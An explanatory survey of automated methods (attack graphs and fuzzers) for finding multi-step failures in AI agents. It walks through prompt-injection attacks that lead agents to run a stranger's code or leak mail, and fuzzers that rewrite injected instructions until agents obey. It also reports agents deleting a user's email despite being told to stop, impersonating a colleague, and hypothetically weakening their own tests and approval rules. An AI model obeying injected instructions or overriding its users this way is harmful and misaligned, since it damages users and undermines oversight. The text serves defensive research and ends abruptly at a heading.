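# Limits of Automated Search for Compound Failures in AI Agents

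## What is a compound failure in an AI agent, and why search for one by machine?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and acting on what they return. It can therefore do harm through its actions as well as its words. A compound failure is a harmful outcome that occurs only when several steps or conditions combine.

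Developers look for such failures partly by automated search, which is any procedure that generates tests, runs or reasons about them, and uses the results to choose further tests without a person directing each one. These searches find real flaws, but it is harder to establish how much they miss. This matters because when a search finds nothing, a developer may want to cite it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

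### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only inside a harness, a layer of software that gives it at least a memory to carry state from one call to the next and tools to act with. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a search query. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the text and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or steps.

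The model's working memory is its context window, the text it receives at each call, which has a maximum length. Many harnesses also keep longer-lived notes in files or databases. The harness enforces permissions by running some actions automatically, asking the user to approve others, and blocking the rest. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, processes and network connections the agent's code can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat permissions and the sandbox separately because one can fail while the other works. For example, an agent inside a working sandbox can still delete files in its own workspace that it had no permission to delete.

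The same model can behave very differently in another harness. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on 50 tasks from a coding benchmark. They also cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. OpenAI's result comes from a single evaluation of its own models, but it suggests that a failure depends on both the model and the harness, and that changing either may remove the failure or introduce a new one.

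An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that trajectories often exceed 40 steps when an agent resolves an issue in a software project, and that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. The final answer can look fine even when the trajectory contains a failure.

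### Four steps that pass

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way for an agent to respond when a user asks it to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, writes the content to a local file, and runs the file.

If a checker at each step sees only that step, all four steps pass. The search query describes the bug, and searching changes nothing. The download fetches text from a public address that the search returned, and text that nobody has run does no damage. Next, the agent writes a file inside the project folder, where it has permission to write. Finally, it runs a script that it saved in that folder a moment earlier, which is ordinary work for a coding agent.

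The sequence has nonetheless turned a stranger's text into a program that runs with the agent's permissions. If the page's author hid a harmful command in the script, that command has now run. The risk came from the content's source, which was clear at the download but no longer visible when the agent ran the file.

The failure requires both the download, which brings in the hostile script, and the last step, which runs it. A developer cannot simply ban the sequence, because the same four steps fix the bug when the script is harmless. A better checker could refuse to run code from the web at the last step, but it would need the file's history to identify such code, so it would still be checking the sequence.

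Besides using the hostile script, an attacker can get in through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page in the search results might contain an instruction to download a particular file.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the logical skeleton of such cases. Simplify the patch example to two abilities. Let *u*₁ be the ability to save text from the web, *u*₂ the ability to run a saved file, and *f* the forbidden outcome in which a stranger's code runs. The rule is

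{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*,

meaning that *f* comes within reach once both abilities are present and not before. An agent with only *u*₁ can never reach *f*, and neither can an agent with only *u*₂, so each is safe when tested alone. Join them and *f* is reachable. Spera is candid that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The result is modest but firm: approving components one at a time cannot guarantee the safety of the whole.

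Spera found that 42.6% of 900 trajectories from public benchmarks contained a step that depended jointly on several earlier ones. These dependencies were a normal part of the tasks, so the figure measures how common the structure is, not how often it becomes dangerous.

Researchers who test agents still often judge each tool call separately. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that behave safely in text also do so in their tool calls, scored each call in isolation. The paper acknowledges that this misses cases where a model queries a patient list and a medication database separately, neither of which is forbidden, and combines the results into information it should not have disclosed.

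### Bad steps and spreading errors

Many agent failures are simpler than compound ones. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that places coding agents in sandboxed software projects, includes a task in which a user asks about one project's cached files. One of the available tools clears the shared cache for every project. An agent that calls it destroys other people's files in a single action, and a check on that action would be enough to prevent the damage.

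An error can also spread. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands its instructions at the first step and builds on the misunderstanding until it falls into an infinite loop. OWASP (2025), a security organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, lists "cascading failures" as a separate risk for agents, in which false signals pass through automated pipelines with growing effect. The harm may appear far from its source, but it still starts with one step that was wrong when the agent took it.

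Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured the distance between a fault and its visible symptom. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. At the median, the fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a further 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Better inspection of early steps might prevent many failures of this kind, but a compound failure has no single faulty step for an inspector to find.

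Single and compound failures are not always easy to tell apart. In the patch example, one could call the hostile script the only fault and say the other steps merely passed it on. As a practical test, a failure is compound if no check that saw only one step, with what was known at that step, could reasonably have rejected that step.

Wang and colleagues discuss an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to how the steps connect. That seems right for the lost time, but the renaming was outside the task, and a check on that action alone could have caught it.

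Hu and colleagues tried to count compound harm by running 13 models on 716 tasks, excluding runs in which the agent did nothing useful or refused unnecessarily. In the remaining runs, harm arose from a sequence of individually benign-looking actions 21.0% of the time on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models. Separately, harm reached beyond its immediate target in an average of 8.9% of runs, which measures how far damage spreads, not quite how far an error spreads. Since 73.8% of these runs contained some safety violation, compound harm was a sizeable minority, and plainer mistakes made up the rest. Every task contained a hazard by design, so these percentages do not estimate rates in daily use. Hu and colleagues also used a language model, helped by some fixed rules, to judge which sequences counted as compound.

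### Harm without an attacker

Ordinary steps can combine badly even when no attacker has planted anything. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked the agent OpenClaw to go through an email inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room in the context window. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a weblog, reposted Yue's explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop.

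A large inbox is harmless, compaction is routine, and permission to delete mail is reasonable for an agent that tidies an inbox. The only safeguard was the instruction to wait, which existed only as text in the context window, and nothing enforced it. Yue had in effect tested the agent beforehand on a small inbox, and it passed because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

Compound failures can also arise when agents can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval rule for that tool. Each edit on its own may not show the full loss of control.

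SABER includes a set of tasks in which the request is reasonable and the workspace contains no malicious instruction. Even on these tasks, Hu and colleagues found compound harm in 15.0% of the runs they counted.

### Too many sequences to list

A careful team might hope to write down the dangerous combinations and test each one. The arithmetic is against it. Wu and colleagues counted 998 tools in 20 popular open-source agent applications, or about 50 apiece. With 50 tools, the number of ordered sequences of five calls is

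50⁵ = 312,500,000.

A reviewer judging one sequence per second without stopping would need almost ten years to judge them all. At 40 calls, a length that agents reach in real software work, there are about 9 × 10⁶⁷ possible sequences.

Most of these sequences are nonsense, such as those that run a file before it exists, and an experienced reviewer would skip millions of them at a glance. But the count leaves out the arguments to each call, and a download from a company's own server is a different case from a download from a stranger's page. It also leaves out what the memory holds, which can matter, as in the inbox example. The model's randomness adds further cases, because it may choose different tools on two runs of the same request. If a failure appears in one run out of twenty, a tester who tries the case once will usually miss it, and would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of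 seeing it at least once.

Machines cannot try everything either. If each run took a minute, one computer would need nearly 600 years to run the five-call sequences alone. An automated search therefore has to choose what to try, and many of its limits come from how it makes that choice.

Much of the work grew out of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before somebody else does. Any search of this kind needs an oracle, which is the rule, program or judge that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of either runs or scenarios in which an attack works, and the two rates can differ widely. If a tester tries an attack five times in each of 20 scenarios and it works exactly once in each, it has succeeded in 20% of the runs and 100% of the scenarios.

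Three families of search are in use. Attack-graph analysis starts from a description of the system (its tools, its permissions and where data can flow), an attacker's starting position and a harmful outcome, and it returns the paths from that position to the outcome. Fuzzing, which tests a system with many generated and mutated inputs, starts from a working agent. The version that Wu and colleagues built takes the agent's tools, with their descriptions and source code, and returns reproducible failures, each with the prompt that triggers it, the malicious input and the record of tool calls. A language-model attacker is a model prompted or trained to make another model or agent fail. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, the attacker receives a harmful task and a target environment, and it produces a sequence of tool calls with the prompts meant to trigger each call.

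A path in an attack graph is hypothetical until someone tries it on the running agent. A fuzzer or a language-model attacker can produce an actual run, but it may still be uncertain whether the oracle correctly classified that run as a failure.

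## How do attack graphs find multi-step failures, and what do they leave out?

An attack graph records what an attacker could gain regardless of the order of tool calls, which avoids checking every possible sequence. To build a logical attack graph, an analyst writes down facts about a system and rules for deriving new facts from them. A program called an inference engine then applies the rules until they produce nothing new. If the harmful outcome is among the results, the analyst can trace it back to the facts that produced it.

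Security teams used to draw attack graphs by hand. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), Sheyner, Haines, Jha and colleagues considered this impractical beyond about a hundred nodes and automated it with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can enter. Jha, Sheyner and Wing explain the method in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002). The analyst specifies that no attacker should ever reach the goal, and the model checker returns any paths that violate this condition.

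The trouble with this method is the number of states. A system with 30 yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰ possible states, which is more than a billion. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) tracks individual conditions instead of whole system states. The tool, built for computer networks, adds each condition to a list once it has proved that an attacker can bring it about, and never removes one, so 30 conditions require at most 30 additions. On a PC of the time, MulVAL analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds.

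### Deriving the patch failure by hand

MulVAL's facts and rules are in Datalog, a small logic language. A rule has the form

*L*₀ :- *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ,

which means that *L*₀ holds if all of *L*₁ to *L*ₙ hold. Four facts and three rules are enough to describe the agent that downloads a patch and runs it. Capital letters stand for anything that fits.

```
F1  strangerControls(page)
F2  canRead(agent, page)
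F3  canWrite(agent, folder)
F4  canRun(agent, folder)

R1  holdsStrangerText(A)  :-  strangerControls(S), canRead(A, S)
R2  strangerTextIn(D)     :-  holdsStrangerText(A), canWrite(A, D)
R3  strangerCodeRuns      :-  strangerTextIn(D), canRun(A, D)
```

The derivation takes three steps:

1. F1 and F2 satisfy R1, with the agent as *A* and the page as *S*. The engine adds holdsStrangerText(agent).
2. That new fact and F3 satisfy R2, so the engine adds strangerTextIn(folder).
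3. That fact and F4 satisfy R3, and the engine adds strangerCodeRuns, the harmful outcome.

On the next pass no rule yields anything new, and the engine stops.

So far the engine has only returned a path the analyst already knew, but it becomes useful as the description grows. Suppose the agent also reads a mailbox that strangers can write to. If the analyst adds the facts strangerControls(mailbox) and canRead(agent, mailbox), R1 applies a second time and the engine returns a second path to the same outcome, even though nobody described an attack by email.

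The graph also helps in choosing a defence. Withdrawing F2 blocks only the path through the web page, while withdrawing F4 blocks both paths but leaves the agent unable to test its own patches. Jha and colleagues studied how to find the smallest set of measures that blocks every path, and gave an approximate method because the exact problem is hard.

Ou and colleagues work through a longer example on a network. An attacker uses one bug to take over a web server and a second to take over the file server behind it. The file server holds programs that employees run on their workstations, so the attacker replaces one and waits for somebody to start it. The administrators intended employees to run these shared programs. MulVAL finds this path because one of its rules covers planted programs.

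### What the guarantee covers

An attack-graph tool finds every path that a set of rules *R* allows from a set of facts *F*. Its engine derives an outcome *g* exactly when some chain of rules in *R* leads from *F* to *g*, and the full graph contains every such chain.

To conclude that *g* cannot happen, the analyst must also assume that *F* lists every relevant condition in the real system and that *R* has a rule for every step an attacker could take or cause. The engine cannot check either assumption.

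The patch example shows how easily the second premise fails. Suppose the developer withdraws F4 and the engine no longer derives the harmful outcome. A stranger's code can still run if the agent can install software packages and installing one can run a script that came with it. The engine has no rule connecting installation with running code, so the graph omits every path that depends on that connection, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing.

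MulVAL's designers knew that its 24 rules did not cover bugs that leak or alter data. The rules left these out because the available bug database was too vague about what an attacker could read or change. As a result, MulVAL could not cover 33 of the 202 catalogued bugs for the Red Hat operating system.

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared the predictions of the tool MulVAL with what human attackers achieved. Two teams from the Swedish defence establishment spent two days attacking 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations and took full control of 40. MulVAL had classed full control as possible for only 6 of those 40 and impossible for the other 34. The attackers succeeded on 29% of all the machines it had classed as impossible and 8% of those it had classed as possible.

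We can conclude little from the 8%, since two days is too short to show that a surviving machine was safe. The 34 misses are harder to excuse. MulVAL's reasoning was valid, but Sommestad and Sandström found that it started from incomplete facts and a mistaken assumption. Each miss involved a flaw that the vulnerability scanner supplying those facts had failed to report. After they added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still missed 27 of the 34 machines because it treated any flaw exploited over the network as giving an attacker only an ordinary user's privileges, whereas these flaws gave full control. Once they corrected that as well, MulVAL predicted all 40.

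Ou and colleagues partly address the problem of missing facts. An analyst can suppose that any two programs contain undiscovered bugs and have MulVAL try every pair. This took 273 seconds for a simulated network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program. An analyst could do the same for an agent by supposing that any one of its safeguards fails. This method would not make up for a missing rule, because an imagined bug still does harm only in ways the existing rules describe.

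### Writing rules for agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. Its facts record which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass data to each other, which ones reach the internet, what model each runs on and which safeguards are missing. Further facts come from a database of known weaknesses in language models, which held 44 records drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments.

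Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications. The first is a trip planner with three agents. An attacker slips an instruction to favour a particular blog into the travel request. The research agent visits the blog, which contains hidden text recommending a place the attacker chose, and the last agent puts that place in the itinerary. The second uses five agents to answer email. The attacker's first message gets the application to disclose one agent's internal instructions in its reply. A second message, disguised as urgent work, gets the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential mail and send back extracts.

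ATAG produced a graph of each attack, but Gandhi and colleagues had staged the attacks themselves and written rules to match, including one for concluding that an agent is vulnerable to "stressful manipulation". The case studies therefore show that Datalog can express such attacks on agents. They do not test whether ATAG can find an attack its designers had not thought of. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications to future work.

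The trip planner's rules are also narrow. They cover only attacks that pass from the agent that receives the request to an agent directly connected to it. If a developer put a translating agent between the two, the engine would no longer derive the dangerous itinerary, even though the translated instruction might work just as well. A more general rule, under which any agent that passes on text also passes on the instructions in it, would close this gap but add many paths that no real agent would follow.

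### Trying the paths on a running agent

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from the agent's own source code and then tests paths through it. The graph shows the agent's components, such as its tools and memory, and how they call each other and pass data. The tool records safeguards and marks components with possible weaknesses, which it collects from public reports about other software and from a language model that scans the code. It then extracts paths that begin where untrusted content can enter and end at a dangerous operation, such as running a command.

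For each path, a language model writes a test input and a conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent towards the operation. AgentLens runs the conversation on the real agent with its safeguards in place and checks for a violation. Security experts then review the findings.

Lv and colleagues applied this to five popular open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. AgentLens extracted 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. These results are much stronger evidence than ATAG's, because AgentLens found flaws that were not in its inputs and demonstrated each one.

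The paths that produced no confirmed vulnerability are harder to interpret. Some may be impossible in practice, but for others the test may have been too weak. When Lv and colleagues generated the tests for Aider five times from the same graph, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities varied between 7 and 8, so one failed attempt does not rule a path out. They did not rebuild the graph each time. Since a language model supplies some of the weaknesses listed in the graph, a rebuilt one might well contain different paths.

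The 44 is also not a count of compound failures. The paths contained 2.05 weak components on average, but every path in MetaGPT had exactly one. In a case from Aider, a project's documentation gave the address of an internal cloud service as though it were a reference page. Aider asked the user to confirm the download, but neither of the two functions that handled the address checked where it led, and the request went out. A single check on the destination would have stopped the failure, even though it took several steps to reach.

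A failure may also require two separate chains of events to combine, such as a hostile script arriving from the web and the agent having loosened a permission during an earlier task. A Datalog rule can require both, but an AgentLens path is a single chain from an entry point to an operation, so it does not directly represent the combination.

To see how much AgentLens misses, Lv and colleagues ran it on a version of the agent OpenClaw with 20 publicly known vulnerabilities. AgentLens found 15. The language model it uses found 0, 2 and 2 in three attempts without the graph, so the graph and the tests help. No list of known vulnerabilities exists for the five coding agents, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish how many remain in them.

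### Letting a language model draft the graph

Attack graphs depend heavily on their rules, which people write slowly, so an obvious step is to have a language model write them. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) did this for MulVAL, with human review, and tested the result on 54 web-security exercises that require the solver to exploit planted flaws.

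The engine derived at least one path to the attacker's goal in all 54 exercises, but in 24 of them no path contained any of the planted flaws. On average, 83.9% of the paths in an exercise were unrelated to the flaws it required. Stevanovic and Wachter note that some of these may be genuine alternative routes, but they did not test them. Four exercises required two flaws together, and the graph included both in only one of them. Finding a path to the goal is therefore weak evidence that the graph includes the flaws an exercise requires.

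In *GARAGE* (2026), Pi, Lee and colleagues went further and had language models write the attack graph itself, with no inference engine. They used four well-documented attacks, all on vehicles (a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3), and gave each model a description of the vehicle's architecture. The models could also draw on a database of 140 security reports and 12,786 catalogued flaws. For each case, the researchers removed that attack from the database, a design known as leave-one-out, and hid the vehicle's name. Eight models made ten attempts at each case, producing 320 graphs in all.

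One of the eight models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored every graph out of 100 for feasibility, including its own. A graph with a broken step got no points for the steps after it. When two of the other models rescored the Jeep and BMW graphs, their rankings largely agreed with Claude's. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 and the five open-weight models 39.2. All eight are now at least a generation old, so newer ones may do better.

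For compound failures, how the models failed matters more than their average scores. They identified the entry point 95% of the time and the final effect on the vehicle 99% of the time, but got the step of running code on the target at least partly right only 15% of the time. Entry points and final effects are much alike across makes, while the steps between them depend on the particular car model's software. The middle steps of an attack on an AI agent similarly depend on the details of its harness, so a similar weakness seems likely there, but GARAGE contains no agents to test this.

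Invented content, such as a flaw with a made-up catalogue number, also appeared in 76.9% of the graphs, so an expert would have to check each graph before relying on it.

The leave-one-out design may also have withheld less information from the models than it appears to. When Pi and colleagues removed the database, the eight models' average score barely changed, from 46.6 to 47.8. The models were evidently relying on what they had learned in training, which may have included published accounts of these attacks. Pi and colleagues caution that the leave-one-out experiment does not test truly new attacks, because reports of other vehicle attacks always remained in the database.

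### Positions that an attacker can lose

MulVAL never removes a fact from its list. Under this monotonicity assumption, an attacker keeps every position they gain, and gaining more never makes a later attack harder. Ou and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for networks, where an attacker who controls a server usually keeps control of it. The assumption also makes the method fast, because the order in which the attacker gains things doesn't matter.

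An agent can lose information it had earlier, however. In the patch example, the harness might shorten the conversation after the download and drop the stranger's text before the agent writes it to a file. The engine would still report the path. This false alarm wastes somebody's time but does not hide a danger. The engine would make the same kind of error if detecting one suspicious instruction made a model less likely to follow the next, so that an early step by the attacker spoiled a later one.

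Other failures happen because something was lost. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email because an instruction to wait had disappeared from its context window. The analyst might want a rule that the agent may delete mail if the instruction is *not* in its context window, but MulVAL's attack rules have no "not". The analyst can get round this by defining a positive fact, instructionLost, and a rule that derives it when the inbox is large and the harness shortens long conversations. This works well enough once somebody has thought of it. A model checker can track what a system loses as well as what it gains, but then the number of states becomes a problem again.

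### Steps that work only sometimes

The rules in the patch example treat whatever the agent is permitted to do as something it will do. If the agent can read the page and write to the folder, R1 and R2 imply that the stranger's text ends up in the folder. A real model might save the text in some runs and ignore it in others. Each rule can instead be read as a statement of what could happen, which is a sensible way to look for dangers, but then the graph doesn't distinguish a path that works once in a million runs from one that works every time.

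The alternative is to attach probabilities to the graph. In 2002, Jha and colleagues did this by treating the graph as a decision process and computing the intruder's chance of success. ATAG uses the attack success rates in its database, which are those reported in the original papers, and multiplies them along a path.

Suppose a path has three steps and that, over the same set of runs, they work at rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying gives

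0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gives the rate for the whole path only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the others. Otherwise, the second factor must be the rate at which step two works given that step one worked, and the third must be the rate at which step three works given that both earlier steps worked.

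The path's actual success rate can be far from the product of the three step rates. Suppose there are 100 hostile web pages, some much more convincing than others. If the 40 most convincing pages get through all three steps and the rest fail at or before the third, the path works at a rate of 0.4, more than three times the product. With the same step rates, every page could instead fail at some step, so that the path never works. Given only the three step rates, the path's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

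Independence between the agents' failures is especially doubtful in ATAG's case studies, because every agent in both applications runs on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. An instruction that tricks one agent has a fair chance of tricking the next.

The surest way to learn the rate for a whole path is to run the whole path, many times.

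## How does fuzzing find failures that need several tool calls?

To run a whole path, a tester needs an input that gets the agent to follow it. A fuzzer looks for such inputs by trial and error. Greybox fuzzing, the most successful kind for ordinary software, uses partial information about each run to choose the next input.

### The greybox loop

A greybox fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

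1. Pick a seed and mutate it, for example by changing one byte.
2. Run the program on the result.
3. Observe whether the program crashed and which branches of its code ran. A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision point.
4. If the run reached a branch that no earlier run had reached, keep the input as a new seed.

The last step helps most with failures that need several conditions. Suppose a program crashes only on one particular four-byte input, and it checks the bytes one at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs an average of

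256⁴ ≈ 4.3 billion runs.

A greybox fuzzer gets credit for each correct byte, because the program then moves on to the next check and reaches a new branch. If the fuzzer always changes one random byte of its latest seed, each run has a 1 in 4 × 256 = 1,024 chance of fixing the next byte. It needs an average of about

4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs.

The fuzzer needs fewer guesses only because it can detect partial progress. If the program compared all four bytes at once, the fuzzer couldn't detect that the first three were right and would have to guess all four together.

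Ordinary programs suit this loop because a run often takes a fraction of a second, the same input usually leads to the same branches, and a crash is easy to recognise. A new branch is also a fair sign of new behaviour. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects.

### What changes for an agent

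Agents take requests in ordinary language, so changing a random byte mostly adds a typo. Fuzzers for agents usually have a language model rewrite the input instead.

The model's choices vary from run to run, so a new sequence of tool calls may have nothing to do with the latest mutation. Each run is also slow and costs money. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 runs per test campaign in their main experiments, which is too few even for the easy version of the four-byte puzzle. A fuzzer for agents therefore has to make much better guesses than a random fuzzer does.

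Branch coverage is a poor guide to those guesses. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may run the same surrounding code whether it reads a file or overwrites it, because the choice happens inside the neural network. A fuzzer that tracked only the branches of that code could miss the difference. A fuzzer also can't rely on crashes to detect harm, since an agent can send a private file to a stranger and finish its run normally.

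### Aiming at a dangerous operation

One response is directed fuzzing, which chooses a target in the code and favours inputs that get closer to it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tool called AgentFuzz. Its targets are sinks, operations such as running code where untrusted data can do harm. AgentFuzz uses a fixed list to find the sinks in an agent's code and traces back the functions that lead to each one. A language model then writes a request that should activate those functions.

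AgentFuzz scores each request after running it, and mutates the one with the highest score:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − *P*.

Here *S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the purpose of those leading to the sink. The distance *x* is the length of the shortest route through the code to the sink from any function that ran. The penalty *P* grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same route, which stops it from getting stuck.

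Liu and colleagues describe an agent with three tools: a web search, a document search, and a document search that also checks permissions. Only the last contains a sink. The model picks the tool while the agent is running, so the code analysis finds no route to the sink from either of the other two. AgentFuzz therefore treats *x* as infinite for both, and distance adds nothing to either score. The plain document search is closer in meaning to the tool with the sink. If the language model rates it 8 and the web search 2, their scores before penalties are 4 and 1, and AgentFuzz continues from the plain document search.

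AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 popular open-source agents it was tested on. It found 26 when Liu and colleagues made it pick requests at random, and 27 when they let it use distance but not meaning. The numbers are small, but they support the view that position in the code is a poor predictor of what the model will do.

AgentFuzz looks only for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. It also follows only chains of functions that call one another, so it does not look for data that one tool saves and another later uses.

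### Tracing the tools that feed a sink

ChainFuzzer, built by Wu and colleagues, extends the backward search from functions to tools. It first scans each tool's source code for a fixed list of dangerous operations: running a shell command, running code, sending a network request, querying a database and filling in a template. A tool counts as a sink only if the data passed to it can affect the dangerous operation, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. ChainFuzzer found 199 sinks among the 998 tools in 20 applications.

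It then works backward from each sink. In the patch example, the sink is the tool that runs files. The tool that writes files can save a file for it to run, the download tool can supply the content to write, and the web search can supply the address to download from.

Matching inputs and outputs in this way also links tools that no sensible agent would use together, so a language model discards chains that seem implausible. This left 2,388 chains, or about 119 per application, compared with the 312.5 million sequences of five calls that 50 tools allow. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found every link correct in 183. They do not report checking the discarded chains, which may include some compound failures, because steps that nobody expects together are easy to dismiss as implausible.

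Next, the agent has to follow the chain. ChainFuzzer writes a step-by-step request, runs it and compares the trajectory with the intended chain. If the agent strayed, a language model identifies the cause, such as a file that did not exist yet or the agent stopping to ask for permission. It then edits the part of the request that caused the problem, and ChainFuzzer tries again. On the sample of 200 chains, this repair raised reachability, the share of runs in which the agent carried out the whole chain, from 27.05% to 95.45%. Neither figure estimates how often an agent follows these chains in daily use, since the requests spell out the steps.

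ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row. It found such requests for 2,213 chains and dropped the other 175. Requiring five consecutive successes makes the results reproducible, but it also makes intermittent failures harder to find. An agent that follows a chain in half its runs has only a 3% chance of following it five times in a row.

Finally, ChainFuzzer plants a test input where untrusted data enters the chain, which may be the user's request or outside content such as a web page. It then checks whether the input had an effect at the sink, such as sending a network request to an internal address. When the model refuses a test input, ChainFuzzer varies the input's form and tries again. Without this step, it would have confirmed 132 vulnerabilities instead of 365.

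Those 365 vulnerabilities came from 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed several tools. When Wu and colleagues turned off chain tracing, ChainFuzzer found only 63. Testing one tool at a time would evidently miss most of the vulnerabilities it finds.

The 365 vulnerabilities outnumber the sink tools, so some must share a tool, and one repair might remove several. The attacker was the user in 225 cases, and the harmful data came from outside content in the other 140. Attacks by the user are a serious problem for an agent that serves strangers over the internet, but less so for one that people run on their own computers for themselves.

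As the Aider case showed, a failure that takes several steps is not always compound. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 97 involved unsafe network requests, and checking the address could stop many of these. Wu and colleagues recommend such checks but do not say how many of the 302 a single check would have prevented.

### Steering by the tools an agent calls

VeriGrey, the fuzzer built by Zhang and colleagues, uses the sequence of tool calls in each run as its signal and does not need a map of the paths through the code.

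The tester supplies an ordinary user task and a list of harmful goals, such as sending a private file to an outside address. VeriGrey plants an instruction for one of these goals in content that the agent will read, then records every tool call and its arguments. If the attack fails but the sequence of tool calls is new, VeriGrey keeps the instruction as a seed. It mutates the seed more times if the instruction led to a new tool, a new transition between tools, or a new overall sequence. For each mutation, VeriGrey gives a language model the failed instruction and the tool calls that followed, and the model rewrites the instruction to make the harmful goal look like a necessary part of the user's task.

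As in the four-byte puzzle, the search can build on a run that gets only partway. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent twice tried and failed to follow a planted instruction to extract private keys, but each attempt used a new command, and the search eventually succeeded.

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates email, travel, banking and chat. Its 97 user tasks have an average of 8.7 harmful goals each. In tests on an AgentDojo agent running GPT-4.1, VeriGrey, which uses feedback, achieved 70.7% of the goals at least once within 100 runs, compared with 37.7% for a simpler fuzzer without feedback.

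Better mutations account for much of this gap. VeriGrey achieved 59.6% of the goals when Zhang and colleagues switched off only the tool-call feedback, but 44.0% without the mutations that tie the goal to the user's task. Feedback mattered more for the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which typically take more steps. Without it, success on these goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%.

VeriGrey also found many failures that a fixed set of attacks missed. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw with ten malicious add-ons from a public collection. With each of three models, OpenClaw followed the harmful instructions in only one of the ten. After VeriGrey rewrote the add-ons, using up to 20 runs for each, OpenClaw followed the instructions in ten, nine or eight of them, depending on the model.

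VeriGrey has since had the same problem. In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran it against agents built on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. That rate isn't comparable with the 70.7% figure, which counts goals rather than individual tests. But they report that VeriGrey still did well against an older model, so the newer one seems to resist it.

ASPIRE, the search that He and colleagues built, found many ways to make the newer agents do harm, so VeriGrey's near-zero success rate does not show that those agents were safe. ASPIRE succeeded in up to 54.1% of its tests in the same simulated environments. Some of its advantage may come from choosing easier goals, because it could choose its own user tasks and harmful goals, while VeriGrey's were fixed.

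The results of AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VeriGrey cannot be ranked because they measure different things. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer count vulnerabilities, but ChainFuzzer's total includes different routes to the same tool, and VeriGrey reports a share of goals. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that the field lacks universally comparable metrics beyond attack success rate.

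### Harms and steps that nobody listed

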